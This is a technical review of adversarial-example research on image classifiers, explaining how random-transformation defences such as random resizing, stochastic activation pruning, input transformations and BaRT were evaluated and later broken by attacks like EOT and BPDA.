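They tested three attackers. The weakest doesn't know about the random steps and attacks the bare network. The next knows about them but computes the perturbation for a single fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The strongest uses 21 fixed patterns: four sizes, each in the four corners and the centre, plus the one size that fills the whole frame. These are the results for Inception-v3, one of the four networks:

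| Attack | Unaware of the random steps | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget of 2 levels | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, budget of 10 levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The simplest attack, one-step FGSM, was the most effective, reducing accuracy to 32.8%, while the iterative Carlini and Wagner attack reduced it only to 62.9%. A one-step attack beating an iterative one is a typical sign of gradient masking. But part of the gap arises because DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack stop just past the decision boundary, so a small shift of the image can easily push the result back across it, whereas FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget. An iterative attack that also used the whole budget would have been a better test.

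Attacking one pattern was no better than ignoring the defence, but attacking 21 was much better, so the obvious next step was to attack more. Xie and colleagues agreed that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible" because making all 12,528 patterns fail at once would take an extremely long time and "may not even converge".

### Why fixed patterns overfit

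When the Carlini and Wagner attack used 21 patterns, the network was only 0.6% accurate on those patterns but 62.9% accurate on freshly drawn ones. A model trained on too few examples shows the same kind of gap between training and test data. The attacker can adjust 268,203 pixel values and has only 21 conditions to satisfy, which stay the same at every step. The optimiser can therefore find a perturbation that depends on exactly how the pixels line up in those 21 patterns.

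Xie and colleagues also ran a test with only four padding patterns. They computed the attack on three and measured accuracy on the fourth, which was 70.2% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. They took this as evidence that padding works, but the test measures how well the attack transfers to a pattern it was not computed on. An attacker facing a four-pattern defence would attack all four.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids overfitting to particular random patterns by drawing new ones at every step. A change that exploits a quirk of one pattern doesn't help on the next, so over many steps the attack mostly keeps changes that work across patterns. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to make adversarial examples that still work in the physical world when the angle and viewpoint change.

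Athalye and colleagues ran EOT against the defended Inception-v3. Their ImageNet tests used 1,000 random images and gave each a random target label, which is harder to achieve than just any mistake. The attack produced the target label every time and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. FGSM had left accuracy at 32.8% with a larger budget of 10 pixel levels, or about 0.039.

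That result is for a network without adversarial training. Xie and colleagues' best model put the same random steps in front of an adversarially trained network, and kept 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack with 21 patterns. A version of it came second among 107 entries in a 2017 contest that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes, scoring 0.924 against 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. Every entry faced the same pool of 156 attacks, so the ranking is evidence about general-purpose attacks but only weak evidence about one designed for this defence. Athalye and colleagues do not report attacking the combination. It probably would have failed, because nearly all of its resistance to iterative attacks came from the randomness. Without the random steps, the Carlini and Wagner attack cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.9%.

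### Ten draws out of ten

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs.

Suppose a perturbation fools the classifier on a share $q$ of all draws. It passes the strict test with probability $q^{10}$, which is 90% for $q=0.99$, 35% for $q=0.9$ and about 0.1% for $q=0.5$. With $q=0.9$, the expected robust accuracy is 10%, but the strict test would give about 65%. Because the test can only overstate robust accuracy, a result of 0.0% is stronger evidence against the defence than the same figure from single runs. If the classifier gets several hundred images wrong on all ten draws, its average accuracy is almost certainly below 1%.

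The attack achieved this without trying every pattern because it only needed to estimate the average gradient. If the gradient for one pixel value has variance $\sigma^2$ across patterns, the average of $n$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$, regardless of how many patterns are possible. Checking the result also requires only a sample. If a classifier gets an image wrong on 300 random patterns in a row, then with 95% confidence it is right on fewer than 1% of all patterns, whether there are 12,528 or 12 billion.

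The computation the attack needs depends on $\sigma$, specifically on how much the gradient varies compared with its average. Moving a photograph by a few pixels keeps most of its content, so the gradients for different patterns are partly similar. Errors also tend to cancel across steps, so an attack of 1,000 steps with ten draws each benefits from 10,000 draws in total. A defence whose draws changed the image much more would be harder to average over, and later defences tried this with larger sets of transformations.

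### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) put the randomness inside the network. They argued from game theory that if attacker and defender play a zero-sum game, the defender's best strategy is generally random. This is a reason to randomise, but it doesn't show that any particular way of randomising is good.

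Their method, SAP for short, treats each layer's activations $h_1,\dots,h_a$ (the values it passes on) as a lottery in which larger values hold more tickets:

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k|h_k|}.$$

The network draws $s$ tickets with replacement. It sets every activation that it never draws to zero, and divides each of the others by its probability of being drawn at least once:

$$h_j\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^{s}}.$$

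The division keeps each activation's expected value unchanged. If a layer has activations 6, 3, 1 and 0, and SAP draws four tickets, the 6 survives 97% of the time and becomes 6.2, the 3 survives 76% of the time and becomes 3.9, and the 1 survives 34% of the time and becomes 2.9. Dropout, a common training technique, also zeroes random activations, but each has the same chance of being zeroed. Because SAP mostly keeps the large activations, it can be added to a trained network without further training.

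Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a CIFAR-10 network with 89.8% clean accuracy, drawing as many samples in each layer as it had activations. Their main attack was FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 random prunings. They report that SAP raised accuracy by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 points at perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 4 levels, and lowered it by 6.5 points on clean images. They also tried adding random noise to the weights or activations, and multiplying them by random factors. None of these changes helped, and the researchers left open why SAP did.

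Athalye and colleagues criticised this evaluation for taking only a single step and said that a gradient from one random draw is useless. The second criticism does not apply to the published paper, which averages over draws and derives the attack on the expected gradient. The paper also includes an iterative attack, but it is very short. Each step moves each pixel value by one level, and the number of steps equals the budget in levels, so at a budget of 4 the attack takes four steps, with ten draws each. SAP kept 76.7% accuracy under this attack.

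In the same experiment, adversarial examples computed on the undefended network, with no knowledge of SAP, reduced SAP's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use those examples too, so a white-box attack that leaves accuracy at 76.7% is not working properly. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to SAP's gradients, which were noisier and took much more computation. With 1,000 draws, one gradient for a batch of 512 images would take about six hours on eight graphics processors.

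Athalye and colleagues also averaged over ten draws per step, but ran the attack to convergence, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps across the defences they studied. They first had to fix the backward pass, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. SAP's scaling is the likely source, because the network divides an activation by its chance of being drawn, which is tiny when the activation is tiny. The chain rule then gives two enormous terms that should almost cancel, and rounding errors can exceed what is left. With the fix, accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015, which is about 4 levels, and to 0% at 0.031. Under the strict ten-out-of-ten count, accuracy was below 10% at 0.031.

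*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) found that these figures came from a flawed 2018 reimplementation, which had made SAP weaker than it should have been. The 2018 attack is not effective against a correct version. The evidence that SAP fails therefore dates from 2020, when a new attack using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1% at 0.031.

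The correction also changes the likely explanation. If averaging over draws was not enough for the attack to succeed but a substitute backward pass was, the main obstacle was probably the gradient through the pruning step, not the randomness. This may be why SAP had appeared to work where plain random noise did not, since noise leaves the gradient easy to compute. In slides for the study's conference talk, Carlini (2018) had acknowledged that the attacks might contain mistakes and pointed to the public code.

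### Total variance minimisation and quilting

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove the perturbation before the image reached the classifier. They tested five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: random cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The other two were new as defences, and Guo and colleagues considered them the strongest.

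Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the simplest image that agrees with them. If $M$ is 1 for the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere, the new image is the $z$ that minimises

$$\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, and $\lambda$ (0.03 here) sets how much smoothness matters. Small, scattered changes make an image less smooth, so the reconstruction tends to drop them.

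Quilting rebuilds the whole image from patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million such patches, each 5 by 5 pixels. For each part of the input, the defence finds the ten most similar patches, picks one at random and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The output contains no pixels from the input, but the attacker can still influence it because the input determines which patches are similar.

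None of the attackers in Guo and colleagues' experiments knew about the transformation. Some also had no access to the classifier and made their adversarial examples on another network. A classifier trained on quilted images withstood 80% to 90% of these attacks. Other attackers had the classifier's weights but didn't account for the transformation. At a normalised distance of 0.06, meaning that the perturbation's Euclidean length was 6% of the image's, accuracy under their attacks was 31% to 50%, depending on the attack and the transformation, compared with 65% to 70% on clean images.

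Guo and colleagues criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle. They argued that their own would be difficult to attack even for somebody who knew the transformation, because the two best transformations are both random and hard to differentiate. They left attacks designed to defeat their defence to future work.

Each of those properties defeats one of the standard remedies when it is used alone. EOT needs a gradient for every draw, which quilting doesn't provide because picking a patch from a list is a discrete choice. BPDA supplies a gradient for one draw, but the next run keeps a different half of the pixels or picks different patches. Athalye and colleagues therefore combined the two. At each step, the attacker runs the real transformation several times, averages the classifier's gradients at the transformed images and applies the average to the original pixels. The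 simpler transformations needed only one remedy: EOT for cropping, and BPDA for JPEG compression and for reducing colour levels.

Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations kept over 60% accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.01, the smallest they considered. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure on Inception-v3, then reduced accuracy to 0% with their own attack, which produced its randomly chosen target label every time. Their paper's text gives the root-mean-square change as 0.05, but its results table gives 0.005. The smaller number is probably right, since pixel values average about 0.5, and 1% of that is 0.005, or just over one level out of 255.

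Athalye and colleagues broke each transformation separately but did not attack the combinations that Guo and colleagues had also proposed. They relied on the earlier finding by He and colleagues that a combination is usually not much stronger than its best part. They also noted that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, though a white-box attacker does know this.

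The combined attack became standard for defences that process the input first. *Stochastic Security* (2020) called it the strongest known attack on them. The paper uses a variant that averages the network's outputs over the random draws before computing the loss. Yet defenders continued to test with only half of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined a later defence that randomly drops pixels and estimates the missing ones, and at first thought it too similar to defences already broken. Its inventors had tested it mainly with BPDA, without averaging over the random masks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks per step. They also noted that dropping pixels is differentiable, so an attacker could use the exact gradient for that operation and approximate only the reconstruction.

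### The other defences in the study

Of the 13 defence papers ICLR accepted in 2018, nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's own design.

| Defence | How it works | Benchmark and budget | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
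| Random resizing and padding | Changes image size and position | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Zeroes random activations | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% (0.1% for the correct version) |
| Image transformations | Rebuild the image | ImageNet, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
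| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can make | MNIST, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

The study counts the first six as completely broken, including those left with 5% and 9% accuracy, which is reasonable because random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Local intrinsic dimensionality is an odd inclusion because its inventors proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence.

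The attacks only partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that its generator can produce exactly, so a perfect version of the defence would return them unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them. The real version only approximates the closest image its generator can produce, so it changes the digits slightly, which was often enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

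Both forms of adversarial training withstood the attacks, though the cascade version had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. Adding a broken defence to adversarial training did not help. PixelDefend made no difference to an adversarially trained network. A thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80% at a budget of 0.031, but this fell to 30% under attack. That was well below adversarial training alone, because the network had been trained against a weak attack.

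Guo and colleagues listed as a weakness of adversarial training that it produces a differentiable network, which an attacker can target with standard methods. Differentiability also lets the defender use those methods to generate strong examples during training and to measure the network's robustness afterwards.

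## Barrage of Random Transforms: more randomness and a three-year wait for a proper test

The random transformations of 2018 failed when used individually, and one response was to combine many of them. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, used 25, all of kinds that attackers could already defeat. Their defence, BaRT, draws up to ten of the 25 for each image and applies them one after another, in random order and with random strengths. A photograph might lose some of its colour depth, then get a swirl with a random centre and radius, then noise, then a random crop. The team chose the ranges of strengths by eye, using ten training images, to keep the pictures recognisable. They also trained the classifier on transformed photographs.

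### The case for combining weak defences

In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, Raff and colleagues say they could defeat each transformation on its own with 100% reliability. They argued that combining transformations makes the attack harder because the attacker needs one perturbation that works under nearly every selection, order and strength, and a change that works against one set of transformations may fail against the next. Earlier combinations had failed, but they used at most three transformations.

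On ImageNet the results seemed to bear this out:

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

Raff and colleagues reported the 36% as a 24-fold improvement over the adversarially trained network's 1.5%. The ratio is so high largely because the baseline was very weak, but 36% would still have been remarkable for ImageNet at the time. With ten transformations, targeted attacks never succeeded.

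The attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. NVIDIA presents the amount of computation needed as part of the protection, by analogy with cryptography, where a system only has to be impractical to break. It also made the result harder for others to check.

### Checks for gradient masking

This was a careful evaluation by the standards of 2019. Raff and colleagues used PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging over 40 random draws at each of 40 steps. For the backward pass, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, a more elaborate form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) than treating the transformation as the identity function.

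They then looked for signs of gradient masking. Over 1,000 images, the average length of the gradient fell steadily from 57.7 with no transformations to 1.3 with ten, so it neither vanished nor exploded. They also measured the absolute cosine similarity between the gradients of successive steps, which is 1 for gradients along the same line and 0 for gradients at right angles. The average fell from 0.28 with no transformations to 0.016 with ten. They took this as evidence that PGD was failing because no single perturbation could work against so many different transformations.

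Noise would produce the same figures. If an average over 40 draws is still mostly noise, successive averages will point in nearly unrelated directions even when a good perturbation exists. Two random directions in the space of 224 by 224 colour images have an average similarity of about 0.002, so a value of 0.016 suggests that the gradients still held some information that a longer attack could use. Neither check could detect a gradient of sensible length that pointed the wrong way.

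### Stand-ins that gave the wrong gradient

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested BaRT and eight other defences with adaptive black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. A thorough white-box test by outsiders came in 2022, when Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt the defence for *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. BaRT's inventors helped with the details but could not release their code or weights. The rebuilt version draws ten transformations from a pool of 26. It correctly classified 88.1% of clean images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

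Sitawarin and colleagues ran the same attack several times, with 40 steps of PGD and EOT at a budget of 16/255, and changed only how they computed the gradient of the transformations. They repeated the test on a version with only the 21 differentiable transformations:

| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy, all 26 | Accuracy, 21 differentiable |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-ins for most of them | 52.3% | 65.3% |
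| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

The right-hand column is the cleaner comparison because none of those 21 transformations needed a stand-in. Using stand-ins anyway made the defence look 39 points more robust than it was. The trained networks did even worse than the identity function, which needs no training.

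Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons. The stand-in networks had six small convolutional layers, so each output pixel could depend only on inputs within about 11 pixels of it. A random crop, once enlarged, can move part of a 224-pixel image much further than that. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks learned from unmodified photographs, but during the attack most of them received images already changed by other transformations. And the chain rule multiplies the gradients of all ten transformations, so one bad approximation can ruin the result.

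Each stand-in had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel in training, which sounds small but allows a typical deviation of a tenth of the colour range. That is about 25 levels, more than the 16 by which the attacker may change a pixel. Even a much closer match in output would not guarantee a similar derivative, and the attack uses only the stand-in's derivative.

The re-test used a rebuilt model and a different dataset, so it doesn't directly check the 36% on ImageNet, but it shows that the method behind that figure can miss a large share of the adversarial examples. The 25.2% is probably too high as well, because it comes from only 40 steps.

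### A stronger attack

Sitawarin and colleagues then asked how robust this kind of defence could be made. They started from 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable operations with smooth versions, and used Bayesian optimisation, an automated search over settings, to find the most robust combination. For Imagenette, the search selected 18 transformations, with 14 applied in each draw. The defence averages the class probabilities over 20 draws and reached 89.0% accuracy on clean images.

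Their attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats these steps:

1. Draw ten sets of strengths for the transformations. All ten share the same selection and order, which changes only at the next step.
2. Run the network on the ten transformed images and average the raw class scores $f$ over the draws: $\bar F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(t(x+\delta;\theta_i)\big)$, where $\theta_i$ stands for all the random choices in draw $i$.
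3. Compute the loss $\max_{j\neq y}\bar F_j-\bar F_y$, which is the gap between the best wrong class and the right one.
4. Compute the gradient, giving extra weight to the network's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry values past a block of layers. The attack halves the part of the gradient that goes through the blocks.
5. Take the sign of the gradient and feed it to several running totals $v_b$, each with its own rate of decay $\mu_b$: $v_b\leftarrow\mu_b v_b+\mathrm{sign}(\hat G)$.
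6. Move the image along the average of these totals and return it to the allowed range.

Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy on each draw and averages the losses. The gradient of the cross-entropy grows as the right label's probability falls, so the draws that the model already misclassifies contribute most to the average gradient, and those it still classifies correctly may contribute almost nothing. The new loss averages the scores before computing the cross-entropy, which gives every draw the same weight. After 800 steps with ten draws each, accuracy was 71.7% under standard EOT and 58.3% with the new loss. Weighting the skip connections as well reduced accuracy to 51.7%.

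That weighting comes from research on transfer. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the defence as an enormous ensemble with every possible random draw as a member, so a perturbation found on some members has to work on the rest. They tried four techniques for improving transfer, and only this weighting helped in every setting.

The running totals in steps 5 and 6 are a form of momentum called AggMo, and they made the biggest difference. The full attack cut accuracy to 6%, compared with 51% without momentum and 23% with AggMo but the old loss. Momentum averages over past steps, so with a decay rate of 0.99, for example, each move's direction depends mainly on the last hundred steps or so, and therefore on about a thousand draws.

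| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack did worst, partly because it usually stops working on an image after a single misclassification, which a random defence can produce by chance.

The new attack does far better than the earlier one on Imagenette, but only 4 points better on CIFAR-10. Either the defence keeps some robustness on CIFAR-10 or both attacks miss many of the same examples, and the results don't show which. CIFAR-10 is also a less natural test of the idea, because some of the transformations work poorly on such small images.

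The experiments also bear on the original argument that weak defences become strong in combination. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the transformations into seven groups and attacked each group alone, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. No group kept more than 8.4% accuracy. The full combination kept 59.6% under a similar attack of the same length with a simpler optimiser. Its accuracy fell to 6.3% only under the complete attack, which needed more than a thousand steps for its results to level off. Combining the transformations slowed the attack considerably, but the attack still found adversarial examples for nearly all images.

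### What sets the cost of the attack

The rebuilt BaRT can choose and order its ten transformations in $26\cdot25\cdots17\approx1.9\times10^{13}$ ways, not counting the choice of strength for each one. But as with random resizing, the attacker only has to estimate the average gradient, so the computation needed depends on how much the gradient varies from draw to draw.

Suppose that the gradient for one pixel value averages $\mu=1$ over all possible draws, with a standard deviation of $\sigma=10$. The average of $n$ draws then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the noise is roughly normal, the estimate has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

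| Draws averaged | Standard deviation | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 62% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% |

If adding transformations leaves $\mu/\sigma$ unchanged, the attacker needs no more draws than before to reach the same reliability. If it halves $\mu/\sigma$, the attacker needs four times as many.

Sitawarin and colleagues make the same point with a standard result on noisy optimisation. After $T$ steps, the remaining error is at most of the order of

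$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}.$$

Averaging $n$ draws per step replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the second term depends only on the total number of draws, $nT$. The result assumes a smooth, convex problem. Attacking a neural network isn't convex, so the result is only a guide here.

Their measurements mostly agree with it. Across their attacks, lower variance went with lower accuracy for the defence. Keeping the same transformations in the same order within each step reduced accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, although it biases each step towards one particular order. The variance of the signed gradients fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but a value that is always $+1$ or $-1$ and averages $m$ has variance $1-m^2$, so $m^2$ doubled from 0.03 to 0.06. By the calculation above, that halves the number of draws needed.

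Variance is only part of the explanation, because more precise gradients don't help an attack that optimises the wrong loss. Doubling the draws per step from 10 to 20 should reduce variance for every attack, but standard EOT became slightly weaker, with accuracy after 200 steps rising from 74.5% to 76.1%. With the new loss, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 62.5%.

### Adding adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the defence on adversarial examples from their own attack, limited to 50 steps per example. This raised robust accuracy from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. Ordinary adversarial training without random transformations did better on both datasets, scoring 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

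Fifty steps is five times the usual number for adversarial training, but it is far too few here. Even with the new loss and the skip-connection weighting, a 50-step attack without momentum left 80.1% accuracy on Imagenette, so the network probably learned from examples that mostly did not fool it. Training with 1,000 steps might work, but it required too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues to try. Adversarial training runs the attack to generate its examples, so noise that slows the attack slows training by the same amount.

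### Small steps instead of averaging

BaRT uses far more randomness than most randomised defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran five published attacks that had used EOT, this time with a single random draw per step, and changed only settings such as the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Original attack (steps × draws) | New attack (steps × draws) | Success of new attack |
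|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 100 × 40 | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

All five original attacks had succeeded every time. The new attacks succeeded nearly as often. They used between 1/150 and 1/30 as many gradient computations in the first two cases, and the same number in the last.

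The reason is that many small steps average out the randomness. In the example above, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the pixel value moves the right way about 540 times and the wrong way about 460, for a net gain of 80 steps, give or take about 32. With steps of a tenth of a level, 80 steps add up to 8 levels, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. With steps of a whole level, the value would keep hitting its limits and clipping would discard much of the progress from earlier steps, so the attack may need smaller steps as well as more of them.

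The table slightly overstates the case. The first row covers only cropping, the simplest of the image transformations by Guo and co-workers, and not quilting. The fourth defence is deterministic. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and the original attack added its own noise to smooth out the resulting jumps. The pruning result also depends on whether the public attack code already included the 2020 correction.

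Averaging helps once there is enough noise. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the colour range to ImageNet pictures, and gave each targeted attack 1,000 gradient computations per image. PGD succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each, against 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. With BaRT's noise injection alone, which is milder, both succeeded nearly every time.

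### Training away the protection

Strong random transformations confuse the classifier as well as the attacker, so defenders usually train it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. A classifier $F$ is invariant to the transformations $t_\theta$ if

$$F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }x.$$

If this holds exactly, the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one on every input, including adversarial examples. Training pushes the classifier towards invariance on every input, though good accuracy on transformed clean images doesn't require it.

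They show the effect in a setting with one-dimensional inputs. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is normal with mean $y$ and variance 1. The best classifier without a defence is the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 1. There are four stages:

| Classifier | Correct on clean inputs | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
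|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x$, no defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Sign of $x+\theta$ | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Retrained: sign of $x+\theta-1$ | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures come from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Adding noise appears to make the classifier more robust. Retraining then moves the decision boundary to suit the shifted inputs, recovering some clean accuracy but losing some of the robustness. The majority vote cancels the remaining noise, and the classifier ends up as it was before the noise was added. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, robustness always falls as invariance rises.

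However, their measure of robustness counts only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The last column shows the usual robust accuracy, which is the product of the first two columns and is 50% at every stage. At this budget the defence doesn't protect any inputs. It makes the classifier get some inputs wrong that the attacker could have changed to a wrong answer anyway, which removes them from the count. Gao and colleagues make a similar point when they attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to prediction errors.

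The results on real images don't depend on that choice of measure. Gao and colleagues used up to six of BaRT's transformations on Imagenette, at a budget of 8/255, and took a majority vote over 500 draws. Before retraining, the attack failed on a noticeable share of images. After retraining on transformed images, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%, so by any measure almost no image was still classified correctly under attack. They did not test the full set of 25 transformations because training on it took too much computation. Gaussian noise gave a similar but weaker pattern. Targeted attacks almost never worked against strong noise before retraining and worked much more often afterwards.

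Sitawarin and colleagues tested seven groups of transformations separately, and the results fit the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, even though each network had been trained on the transformations it used. Noise injection had the lowest clean accuracy, 80.9%, and the highest robust accuracy, 8.4%. Lossy compression had 83.6% clean and 3.6% robust accuracy, and geometric changes had 88.4% and 0.8%. The other four groups all had over 94% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

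In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a shorter account of their work, Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against a white-box attacker, apart from its use in proofs of robustness. They suggest splitting a task into independent parts that a model can solve separately, then choosing among the parts at random. For instance, a system that listens for a spoken keyword could use a randomly chosen part of the sound spectrum. If the model does well on each part and adversarial examples for one part don't fool it on the others, the attacker has to spread the same budget over all of them.

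## Choosing one classifier at random: a case where the standard adaptive attack was itself at fault

A randomised ensemble applies this idea to whole networks by drawing one of them for each query. With two networks and known odds, the attacker can compute the average loss exactly instead of estimating it from noisy samples, so such an ensemble looks much easier to attack than BaRT. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence of this kind and tested it with an attack that maximises the exact average loss. The attack missed a large share of the adversarial examples because the average loss was the wrong quantity to maximise.

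### A game between classifier and attacker

Pinot and colleagues describe robustness as a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The defender chooses a classifier $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker knows $h$ and chooses an attack $\phi$, a rule that gives, for every input and label, the place within the budget to move the input to. The attacker's score is

$$R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

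where $R$ is the share of inputs that $h$ then gets wrong and $\lambda\Omega$ is a price for attacking. $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them.

They added the penalty for moving inputs because, without it, an attacker has no reason to leave any input alone, even when moving it makes no difference. Attack and defence can then be stable. For example, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves and the attacker pushes both towards the middle, the defender's best boundary stays where it was. They prove that with any positive penalty, no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack is stable. The attacker moves only the inputs close to the boundary, the defender then does better by relabelling that zone, and the new boundary exposes other inputs.

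Their main theorem says that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. Take any $h_1$, let $\phi$ be the best attack against it, and let $h_2$ be the best classifier against $\phi$. Suppose the system answers with $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and with $h_2$ otherwise, where

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1 .$$

Then the attacker's best score is strictly lower against the mixture than against $h_1$ alone. This version of the result applies when the attacker is penalised for the share of inputs it moves.

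The paper illustrates the gain with a drawing of two groups of points. The attacker can fool the ordinary classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training prevents 5 of those attacks but allows 4 new ones, which leaves 7. A mixture with even odds makes 6 of the original attacks succeed only half the time and adds 3 new ones that also succeed half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is $8-3+1.5=6.5$.

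The theorem assumes two classes, an attacker who doesn't randomise, and data that can fall anywhere in the input space. It doesn't quantify the improvement. Its most important assumption is that the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for changing an image. An attack that fools only $h_2$ gains the attacker $1-\alpha$, and the condition on $\alpha$ makes the penalty larger than this gain, so the attacker has no incentive to attempt such an attack. An ordinary robustness test has no penalty for changing an image, so $h_2$ loses this protection. The condition also becomes very restrictive as the penalty shrinks. At $\lambda=0.01$, the system must use $h_2$ for less than 1% of its answers.

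### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a defence they called boosted adversarial training. They first trained $h_1$ by ordinary adversarial training. They then generated adversarial examples against $h_1$ and trained $h_2$ on them in the normal way, without attacking $h_2$ itself. They set the odds of using each classifier by trying several values, and their published results use $h_1$ for 80% of answers and $h_2$ for 20%.

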